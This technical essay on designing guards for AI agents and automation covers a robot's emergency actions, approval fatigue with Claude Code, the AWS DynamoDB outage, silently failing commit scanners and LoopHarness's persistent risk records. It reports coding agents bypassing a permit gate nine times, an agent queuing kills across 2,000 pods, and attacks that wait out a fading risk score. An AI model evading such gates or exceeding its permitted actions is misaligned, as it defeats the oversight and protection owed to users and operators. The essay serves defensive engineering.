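Software that refuses a request usually leaves things as they were, but a moving machine keeps moving. If a robot travels at one metre per second and the guard that checks its commands takes two seconds to report an error, the robot moves two metres in that time. If the guard then refuses the command to stop, the robot keeps going.

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes a failure policy for robots controlled by language models. An operator approves a mission in advance, and a guard checks each action against it. The guard fails closed for ordinary actions, refusing them if its information about the robot's state is stale, a field is missing or the checking code raises an error. A small set of emergency actions stays authorised under a separate policy, such as stopping motion, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position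 and asking a person for help.

The emergency actions do not let the model bypass the guard, because each has its own narrow conditions and somebody has to authorise the set in advance. If the guard crashes, the robot's controller must not carry out the model's raw commands, so Chepuri and Srivastava want the guard to be a mandatory part of the path from the model to the motors.

The four emergency actions require different amounts of information. Stopping needs almost none about the surroundings, so it is usually safe when that information is out of date. Returning to a safe position requires the robot's location, which may be the information it has lost. Releasing force could drop a heavy object on somebody. A designer would therefore need to rank the actions by the information they require and fall back to the one that requires least. Even stopping is sometimes wrong, for example in the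 doorway of a burning building. The policy is a reasonable design, but Chepuri and Srivastava's experiments do not test the emergency actions, so there is no evidence yet of how it performs.

Software agents could have a similar list, with actions such as pausing a job, taking a snapshot of a disk and alerting the owner, which all limit damage and are easy to undo. The developer should write the list before anything goes wrong. An agent that can declare an emergency itself can bypass every refusal, and the PocketOS agent was also trying to fix a problem.

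### Why asking a person also has a cost

An agent that cannot confirm a precondition will often ask its user. Nothing happens until the answer arrives, so asking delays the action just as refusing does. If the agent asks at 6 pm and the user replies at 9 am, the agent has in effect refused for 15 hours. Where a robot needs a supervisor's approval, Chepuri and Srivastava expect that the wait for people may exceed the computing time. Sometimes nobody is there to answer. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the program asks the user what to do after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If it is running unattended, it shuts down instead.

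Asking for permission also makes later requests less useful. Anthropic calls it "approval fatigue" when people see so many permission prompts that they stop paying close attention to them. It found that Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97 per cent.

If 97 per cent of the commands are fine, a careful reader would approve 97 per cent, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read the plans, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

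In an experiment, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

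Fatigue would explain the fall from 17 to 5 per cent, but the testers who saw the most prompts may have been less careful to begin with. The testers also had none of their own work at stake, so developers may be more alert on real projects. And Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default.

Developers can easily fall into the habit of approving prompts without reading them. Suppose a developer sees 100 prompts a day and 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, so a dangerous one appears about once every ten working days. Reading each prompt for 15 seconds takes 25 minutes a day. Approving immediately saves that time and gives the right result 999 times in 1,000, and the damage from the other one may not appear until later. The developer therefore gets almost no feedback that would reward reading.

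Many users turn off permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users have either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed.

### What an inattentive approver is worth

As the first section showed, asking a careless person can be worse than refusing. If the person catches only a share k of the wrong deletions, asking is worth

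pB − (1 − p)(1 − k)L − c.

The table uses the earlier values (B = 1, L = 500 and c = 0.1). It assumes that the agent is right 99 per cent of the time and that users catch wrong deletions as often as the testers caught dangerous commands.

| Who answers | Share of wrong deletions caught | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| A reliable person | 100% | 0.89 |
| The least attentive person worth asking | 82% | 0.00 |
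| A tester early in a session | 17% | −3.26 |
| An average tester | 13.6% | −3.43 |
| A tester after 50 or more prompts | 5% | −3.86 |

Deleting without asking is worth −4.01, so a tired approver is barely better than no approver. The approval prompt may even do harm if a developer counts it as a safeguard and leaves out a check in code.

The most direct remedy is to ask the user for approval less often. In auto mode, Anthropic allows edits inside the project folder without a check, because users can review them through version control. If a classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task, so most refusals never reach the user. On 10,000 ordinary tool calls, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent. It also missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, so it can't replace careful human review, which Anthropic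 still recommends for high-stakes changes to production systems.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users move towards automatic approval but interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual. Interrupting works for mistakes that unfold slowly, but it would not have saved the PocketOS database, which was deleted in nine seconds.

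### A rule for setting the default

No single default suits every action, so a developer should choose one for each tool. The choice matters only when a check returns "unknown", because the agent should always refuse when a check returns a clear "false".

Let W be the harm if the action is wrong and D the harm of waiting if it is right. Acting loses (1 − p)W on average, and waiting loses pD. The first section's threshold then applies, with the harm of delay in place of the benefit of acting:

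p > W / (W + D).

Delay usually gets worse with time. If the harm grows by r an hour, acting becomes better than waiting after

t = (1 − p)W / (pr) hours.

There is often a third choice, a reversible substitute such as archiving a message instead of deleting it. Let w be the harm the substitute does if the action was wrong, and d the harm that remains if the action was right, because the substitute does only part of the job. The expected harm from the substitute is (1 − p)w + pd. The developer should pick whichever of the three choices has the lowest expected harm.

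The substitute is often the better choice because most of W comes from the action being irreversible. Anthropic's harm scale also accounts for reversibility, running from 0, for a fully reversible change in the user's own workspace, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Deleting rows from a production database scores 7.

The table applies the rule to three actions, using invented values and a one-hour delay. The last three columns give the average loss.

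| Action | p | W | Harm of delay per hour | Act | Wait | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a leftover draft | 0.99 | 500 | 0.0004 | 5 | 0.0004 | 0.05 (archive) |
| Revoke a leaked key | 0.9 | 50 | 100 | 5 | 90 | 1 (suspend) |
| Stop a runaway job | 0.8 | 500 | 60 | 100 | 48 | 8 (pause) |

### Deleting a draft

A leftover draft does almost no harm, set here at 0.01 a day. Archiving the wrong message does more, set at 5, because the user may look in Sent Items and not find it. With these values, archiving the draft becomes better than waiting only after the check has been unavailable for about five days. Deleting it becomes better than waiting only after about 505 days.

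By default, the assistant should therefore refuse to delete drafts, and it should not go ahead with the deletion after a timeout. If clutter becomes a problem, it can label the draft as a probable leftover and leave it where the user expects to find it.

### Revoking a leaked key

Suppose an agent finds a company's access key on a public website, but the service that records who uses each key is down, so the agent cannot tell whether revoking the key would interrupt something important. Revoking a key is destructive because most providers will not restore it. If revoking it turns out to be a mistake, the main harm is an outage that lasts until the company issues a new key.

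Waiting is much more dangerous, because anyone who finds the key can use it. With the values in the table, revoking the key becomes better than waiting after 3 minutes 20 seconds. Suspending the key is better still, because the owner can switch it back on. Suspension becomes better than waiting after 40 seconds, which is too short for most users to answer a question. The agent should suspend the key first and tell the owner immediately. If the provider offers no suspension, the agent should revoke the key.

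This default fails open, but only for the check that is unavailable. The guard can still compare the published key with the one the agent is trying to suspend, because that comparison needs no outside service. If they don't match, the guard should refuse, because suspending the wrong key would cause an outage and leave the leaked one working. As with the robot's emergency actions, the developer also has to authorize the agent in advance to suspend keys.

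### Stopping a runaway job

A runaway job is a program that keeps consuming money or computing power without doing anything useful. An agent that tries to stop one can pick the wrong job. Anthropic describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the company's computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode is designed to block such an action, since the job might have belonged to someone else.

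Anthropic reported another internal case in which the damage could have been much wider. Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of programs running on a cluster). It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of graphics processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

In the table, stopping the wrong job costs 500 because its owner loses unsaved work. Pausing it costs 20, since the owner can resume it. A paused job may still occupy a machine, which adds 5 an hour if the job was a runaway. Pausing beats waiting after about five and a half minutes and stays better than stopping for the first 24 hours.

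In the overnight example, the loss depends heavily on what the agent does while it waits for an answer. If the agent asks at 6 pm and leaves the job running until the user answers at 9 am, the average loss is 720, compared with 64 if it pauses the job before asking.

This holds only if the pause is reversible. Some programs lose their network connections or place in a queue when paused, so the developer should test for this before relying on pausing. The permission should also cover only one identified job at a time, because pausing 2,000 jobs by mistake would itself cause an outage.

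## Why guards fail after they are installed

A guard can work when a developer installs it and later let through the same mistake it was meant to stop. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had such a guard in the automation behind its database service, DynamoDB. On the night of 19 October 2025, the guard approved an update that was safe at the time, but the automation applied it long after it had become dangerous. Customers could not connect to DynamoDB in AWS's Northern Virginia region for nearly three hours, and faults in other services continued until 2:20 pm the next day. The incident involved ordinary automation software and no AI agent.

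### How an old plan replaced a new one

To connect to DynamoDB, a program first looks up the service's name in DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses. The addresses change often, so AWS updates the directory automatically. One program, the planner, keeps writing plans that list the addresses to use. Three copies of a second program, the enactor, apply the plans, so that updates continue if one copy breaks.

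Before an enactor starts applying a plan, it checks that the plan is newer than the last one applied. When it finishes, it deletes much older plans. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how these steps interfered with each other. Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, gave more detail in a talk that Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The plan numbers below follow Howard's simplified example.

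1. Enactor A picks up plan 110 and confirms that it is newer than the plan in force.
2. A needs a lock before it can change the directory. It fails to get one several times in a row and waits between attempts, while the planner writes many newer plans.
3. Enactor B applies plan 145 everywhere and starts its clean-up.
4. A finally gets the lock and applies plan 110 to DynamoDB's main regional name, replacing plan 145. It does not repeat its check.
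5. B's clean-up deletes plan 110 because it is far older than plan 145. The regional name now leads to no addresses at all.
6. The enactors can't repair this. Each update also has to save the previous plan for a possible rollback, and the previous plan no longer exists.

A program that looked up the name got a successful reply with nothing in it. Engineers had to restore the records by hand.

The result of A's check was out of date by step 4. The clean-up in step 5 made a different mistake. It deleted plans because they were old, but the precondition for deletion was that nobody was using them. Old plans are normally out of use, so the two tests usually give the same result.

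AWS already had a way to make an update conditional, but it applied this only to the lock. The lock is itself a record in the directory, and every update deletes and recreates it:

```
in one all-or-nothing update:
    delete lock record     (owner and expiry as last read)
    create lock record     (same owner, new expiry)
    point regional name at plan 110
```

If another enactor has taken the lock, the first line fails and nothing changes. But at step 4, A held the lock. The same technique could probably also have tested the plan, if the update had begun with an instruction to delete the regional name as it was at step 1. The name had changed since then, so the update would have failed, much as a conditional delete fails when its condition is not met. AWS has not said whether its repair works this way.

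### What AWS changed

AWS first switched off the planner and the enactors in every region. This froze the directory, so AWS could not add capacity automatically, but customers elsewhere could still reach working machines. According to Kazuya's transcript, engineers had fixed the race condition and validated the fix by 22 October, and the repaired automation was running in all regions by 28 October.

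AWS also promised extra protections against applying incorrect plans. For the services that failed afterwards, it promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove at once, add a test of how its server-management system recovers, and better control incoming work when queues grow.

Howard said the least useful incident reviews he reads recommend only fixing the bug and adding a test for it. Those remedies keep the same race condition from recurring but don't prevent different ones. A rule that the regional name must always resolve to at least one address would have blocked step 5 regardless of the order of earlier events.

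After the outage, his team built a formal model, a mathematical description of the system that a program can use to check every possible order of events. The model showed that the original design had no such race and that later code changes had introduced it. Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) points out that a model built at the design stage would therefore have missed the fault. Because a proof applies only to the version it was written for, the team also used Amazon's AI assistant to compare the model with the code running on the day of the outage, and found the relevant differences. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* reports that AWS plans to use formal methods even for systems like this one.

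### A guard that found nothing because it did not run

The AWS check ran and returned a correct result that later went out of date. In *A Warning That Doesn't Block Is a Bug* (2026), Rajiv Pant, who publishes tools for AI coding agents, describes a guard that sometimes did not check anything. The guard is meant to scan each commit (a saved set of changes to code) for passwords and confidential text, and to block the commit if it finds any. Leaking a password can be as hard to undo as deleting data.

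A helper program supplied the list of patterns to scan for. The helper needed another piece of software, and when that was missing, it failed and returned nothing. The guard treated this as an empty list and approved the commit. In outline, it worked like this:

```
patterns = output of helper        # empty if the helper fails

for pattern in patterns:
    if commit contains pattern:
        refuse

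allow
```

If the list is empty, the loop never runs and the code goes to "allow". A mail guard would have the same fault if it downloaded a list of protected messages and allowed everything else to be deleted. One failed download would leave the whole mailbox unprotected.

Pant's guard printed a warning about the missing software, but the commit went through and nobody noticed the warning. His computer had three versions of the Python programming language, and only some sessions used a version that lacked the software. The guard worked in his normal sessions, so he had little reason to suspect it. He found the extent of the problem only through an audit.

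| What happened | Patterns loaded | Commit |
|---|---|---|
| The guard scanned and found nothing | All | Allowed |
| The helper failed | None | Allowed |

A long quiet period does not distinguish the two rows. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a guard is broken, and 1 commit in 1,000 contains something it should block. If b is the chance that it is broken, r the share of dangerous commits and n the number of commits without a refusal, the chance that the guard is broken becomes

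b / (b + (1 − b)(1 − r)^n).

After 100 commits without a refusal, the probability that the guard is broken is 5.5 per cent, so the owner has learned almost nothing. After 1,000 it is 12.5 per cent, because a working guard would probably have refused something by then. A lack of refusals is weak evidence that the guard is broken, though most people would take it as a sign of safety.

Pant rebuilt the guard so that it blocks the commit unless the scanner sends an explicit success signal with its results. The guard also blocks the commit if its settings are missing, if it can't read an exception to its rules, or if the rules belong to a different version of the scanner. The new helper needs only Python's standard library, and Pant confirmed that all three versions of Python produce identical rules.

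Apache Magpie's guard on agents' git commands also relies on Python's built-in library. If the version of Python is too old, the guard looks for a newer one and exits with an error if it can't find one. An error stops the agent only if the program that called the guard treats it as a refusal, so a developer has to test the guard and that program together.

### Installed but never switched on

Later the same month, another of Pant's guards failed to run. *Two vendors, one standard*, his account of a software upgrade, describes a new commit check that had passed all its tests. The setting that activates it was missing on the machine it was supposed to protect. Commits went through there while the check reported that it was absent.

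The tests had called the check directly and supplied the setting themselves. They showed that the check worked once somebody had switched it on, but not that anybody had. In *Two vendors, one standard* (2026), Pant now asks for evidence of four things:

- the right version is on the machine
- the normal workflow calls it
- the running check has read the correct settings
- a forbidden action leaves the data unchanged

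After he activated the check, its first action was to refuse a commit from the session that had activated it, because the commit lacked a required attribution.

His earlier remedy for silent failures was a health check he calls a "doctor". It confirms that the guard is in place, can read its rules and matches its source code. It runs when he installs the guard, when he sets up a new machine and at the start of each working day, so a fault should stay hidden for at most a day. A health check can also miss faults, so attempting a forbidden action on test data is better proof that the guard works. All of this comes from one developer's account of his own machines, so it doesn't show how common the fault is.

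### Guards that start afresh with every run

Some guards fail because their count of an agent's mistakes resets on a schedule. Suppose a guard stops an agent once users have undone three of its deletions, and the agent runs every night and makes two wrong deletions that users undo. If the count returns to zero with each run, the guard never stops the agent, which makes 60 wrong deletions in 30 nights. A guard that kept the count between runs would stop it on the second night.

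In *Safety Does Not Compose*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in agents that work unattended through a series of tasks. They were concerned with attackers who spread an attack over several runs or wait. Their system, LoopHarness, keeps records across runs, including a risk score, rejected tasks, approvals received and completed tasks.

One experiment tested only how long the guard remembered a warning. The agent received ten tasks in a row. Early on, the guard recorded suspicious evidence with a score of 0.8, and one later task was allowed only if the score had fallen below 0.5. The table shows how often the agent carried out that forbidden task in 200 attempts per setting.

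| What happens to the score | After 1 quiet run | After 2 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It resets after each run | 97.5% | 95.5% | 97.5% |
| It falls by 30 per cent each run | 0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| It stays | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The middle row follows from arithmetic. After one quiet run the score is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, which is still too high, and after two it is 0.392. In general, a score of ρ that shrinks by a factor γ each run drops below a limit θ after

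k > log(ρ/θ) / log(1/γ)

runs. This does not depend on how long the agent will go on working. An attacker who can wait two runs can therefore get past a guard with a fading memory in a deployment of any length. The share of ordinary tasks completed was about the same with all three methods, between 95.5 and 97.5 per cent.

The other records mattered too. In one test, a task that the guard had already rejected came back with an approval issued before the rejection. The agent carried out the task in 97.5 per cent of attempts without the component that checks for such outdated approvals, and in none with it. A mail assistant needs the same check, because if a guard refuses a deletion on Monday, an approval from Sunday should not let it through on Tuesday. In another test, the agent received a task it had already finished, and the record of completed tasks cut repeats from 97 to 0.5 per cent.

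Across five such tests, 0.1 per cent of attacks succeeded against the full LoopHarness system, compared with 88.4 to 97.6 per cent against the alternatives. The gap would be smaller in ordinary use, because each attack broke a rule that one of LoopHarness's components is meant to enforce. The tasks also overlapped with those used to tune the system. On separate tasks with a different set of attacks, a guard without lasting records let 6.2 per cent of attacks through over 20 runs, and LoopHarness let through none. Wu and colleagues ran each experiment with only one random seed and one assignment of models.

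Keeping the score forever can also block legitimate work. When an attacker did nothing except trigger the permanent warning, none of the affected sessions completed all of their legitimate tasks. The tested system had no safe way to clear the warning. Wu and colleagues suggest a verified clearance for a specific task, so that the gate never reopens just because time has passed. In practice, someone has to be available to give that clearance.

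### Another way to reach the same data

A guard can block only the actions that pass through it. In *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes a gate he built to slow down the AI agents that write code for his app, Zabriskie. Each set of changes needed a permit file and proof that the tests had passed. Agents skipped, broke or bypassed the permit nine times.

Some of Meiklejohn's repairs only added written instructions, which have the same weakness as rules in an agent's memory file. He then wrote a check that ran before an agent uploaded its changes, but someone had to install it separately in every copy of the project. An agent could still upload unchecked changes from any copy that lacked it.

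At one point the installed check examined the files on the developer's computer instead of the version about to be uploaded. A later repair made it rewrite the proof file and then block every upload because that file had changed.

Then an update that had passed the gate left every page of the app blank during a live concert. The tests had covered only the loading screen, which worked. Restoring the previous version through the gate would have taken about ten minutes, so Meiklejohn restored it directly in the control panel of Railway, the hosting company from the PocketOS case. That was probably the right decision, but anybody with his Railway access could bypass the gate and change the live app in the same way. He needed an emergency route with its own narrow check, like the robot's pre-approved emergency actions.

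A developer may put a guard on an email assistant's delete tool but forget other ways messages can be deleted, such as an automatic retention rule, a second agent with its own login, or a command that empties a folder. A conditional delete doesn't guard against these unless the server requires a condition on every delete request, because another program can send a request without one.

### A change at the provider

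A guard can fail even if its code stays the same, because the service it depends on can change. MailMate's clean-up of drafts became dangerous this way in 2013, when Gmail changed how it handled deletions.

Of the two status rules in the first section, the one that refuses only "sent" messages can fail open when a new status name appears. The one that requires "draft" fails closed, but if the provider renames that status, the user gets many false refusals until a developer updates the guard.

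Pant's rule that the scanner and its settings must agree on a version can help here. A guard can store the provider's interface version that its developer tested, and block the deletion if the provider reports another. Providers also change behavior without changing a version number, so a daily trial on a test account is safer. The trial creates a draft, sends it, and then runs the clean-up, which tries to delete it using the old status. If the sent copy disappears, the developer should suspend the clean-up for everyone.

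### When people switch the guard off

False refusals give people a reason to remove a guard. Suppose an agent attempts 200 deletions a day, the guard wrongly refuses 1 in 200, and 1 deletion in 10,000 is dangerous. The user sees one false refusal a day and one correct refusal every 50 days. After a few weeks, the user could reasonably assume that the next refusal is false too.

Git lets a developer skip checks on a commit by adding "--no-verify" to the command. Pant argues that every false refusal makes people more likely to use it. When his guard twice blocked his own work on the list of sensitive patterns, he added a narrow exception instead of skipping the check, and the project's history recorded it. His older exceptions applied to any folder with a matching name, wherever it was, so a badly named folder could escape the scan. The new ones name an exact location, and no exception applies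 to passwords.

Pant also writes that his agents never use the bypass. Meiklejohn's nine cases suggest that this isn't true of agents in general. The difference may come from the models, the instructions or the approved way through that Pant's guard offers, but two developers' accounts aren't enough to determine the cause.

Switching a guard off is sometimes right. During the AWS outage, the checks that remove faulty machines from load balancers began to fail for healthy ones, and the automatic response took working machines out of service. AWS engineers disabled that response at 9:36 am, which resolved the connection errors, and restored it at 2:09 pm, after the cause had gone. Many disabled guards are never restored. A developer can avoid this by giving each such exception an owner and an expiry time, so that the guard returns unless somebody renews the exception.

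### A test plan for recurrence

Each route calls for a different test, and a guard that passes one may fail the others.

| Route | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The check goes stale | AWS's delayed enactor | Pause after the check, change the state, then resume |
| The check does not run | Pant's commit scanner | Remove something it needs, then attempt a forbidden action |
| Its records reset | The fading score in Wu and colleagues | Trigger a refusal, start a new run and try again |
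| Another tool reaches the data | Meiklejohn's direct rollback | Attempt the action with every login that might allow it |
| The provider changes its service | Gmail in 2013 | Repeat a forbidden deletion daily on a test account |
| Someone relaxes the guard | "--no-verify" | List all exceptions and attempt a forbidden action through each |

The first test of a guard should recreate the incident that led to it. The test has to hold one step back to force the original order of events, because Howard warned that engineers might run an ordinary test a million times without seeing the order behind the AWS outage.

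timetobuildbob, in *A Safe Commit Wrapper Needs a Real Critical Section*, shows how to do this for a tool that makes safe commits. The tool had checked for unexpected changes and then waited for a lock, so its check could go stale while it waited, as in the AWS case. In the new test, one process holds the lock while a second starts the tool. The test changes the files during the wait, releases the lock and confirms that the tool refuses to commit. A second test changes the files between the tool's first check and its last. If a later developer simplifies the code and brings back the old fault, these tests will fail.

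The earlier test of the mail clean-up, which sends a draft during a pause before the deletion, works the same way.

The developer should test the guard by making the status lookup time out, return nothing, return an unknown status, and return a malformed reply. In each case, the guard must refuse the action and leave the message in place. Malformed replies need their own test because programs often handle them differently from errors. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account-lookup system if the lookup failed. During an outage, the lookup returned invalid replies instead of failing, so the bypass did not start and the site locked out legitimate customers.

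A guard needs to cover every way the data can be deleted, so the developer should start from the data and list every program, login and automatic rule that can remove it. *Two vendors, one standard* recommends trying an allowed and a forbidden action through each route, on two copies of the same data. The allowed action matters because a guard that refuses everything would pass a test that used only forbidden actions. The tester also has to confirm that the guard stopped the forbidden action, since an expired password could have stopped it instead. If a route is too risky to test, the developer should record it as unprotected.

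The guard should log each refusal as "unsafe", "unknown" or "check failed". It should also log approvals, so that readers can tell a day without refusals from a day when the guard never ran. A useful entry gives the run, the item, the age of the status reading and the version of the guard.

The log should be easy for a tired person to read. When DynamoDB failed, one alarm indicated the cause, but the team took 15 minutes to find it among hundreds. The plans also had long random identifiers instead of readable names, which slowed the engineers further.

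### How many clean races are enough?

A guard may pass every test and still fail occasionally. Let p be the chance that it loses data when it meets a race. If the races are independent, the chance of n in a row without a loss is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

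The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996.

| Races without a loss | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

A guard that handles 30 races without a failure could still fail in almost one race in ten. That may be acceptable if races are rare. If 1 deletion in 100 involves a race, a 9.5 per cent failure rate would lose a message in about 1 deletion in 1,000, which is within the decision rule's limit of 2 in 1,000 for L = 500. At 100,000 deletions a day, that could still be up to 95 lost messages a day.

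Only encounters with a race count towards n. Suppose a company clears 1,000 drafts a day and a user sends 1 in 10,000 of them between the check and the deletion. A race then occurs about once every ten days. A month without complaints contains about three races, so a failure rate of 63 per cent is still possible. Reaching 300 races would take more than eight years. According to Howard, AWS had used its locking method for years before the outage.

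Replays can supply races much faster, but repeating the same race 300 times tells a tester little more than running it once. Wu and colleagues similarly note, in discussing repeated attacks, that a guard with fixed rules always returns the same result for the same input. A tester has to vary the length of the delay, the kind of message, the mail program and the server load, in roughly the proportions that occur in real use. The bound then applies only to that mixture, not to races nobody thought of.

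The bound also holds only if somebody notices every loss. If the company detects only half of them, the bound doubles, so the failure rate could still be as high as 2 per cent after 300 races with no detected loss. Comparing the provider's record of sent messages with the Sent Items folder would find losses that users miss. One detected loss in 300 races raises the bound from 1 to about 1.6 per cent, even if the developer believes it was a freak event.

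When the guard, its settings or the provider's service changes, the count of past successes, n, restarts at zero. The race conditions that AWS's original design had handled safely were not evidence about the code that replaced it.
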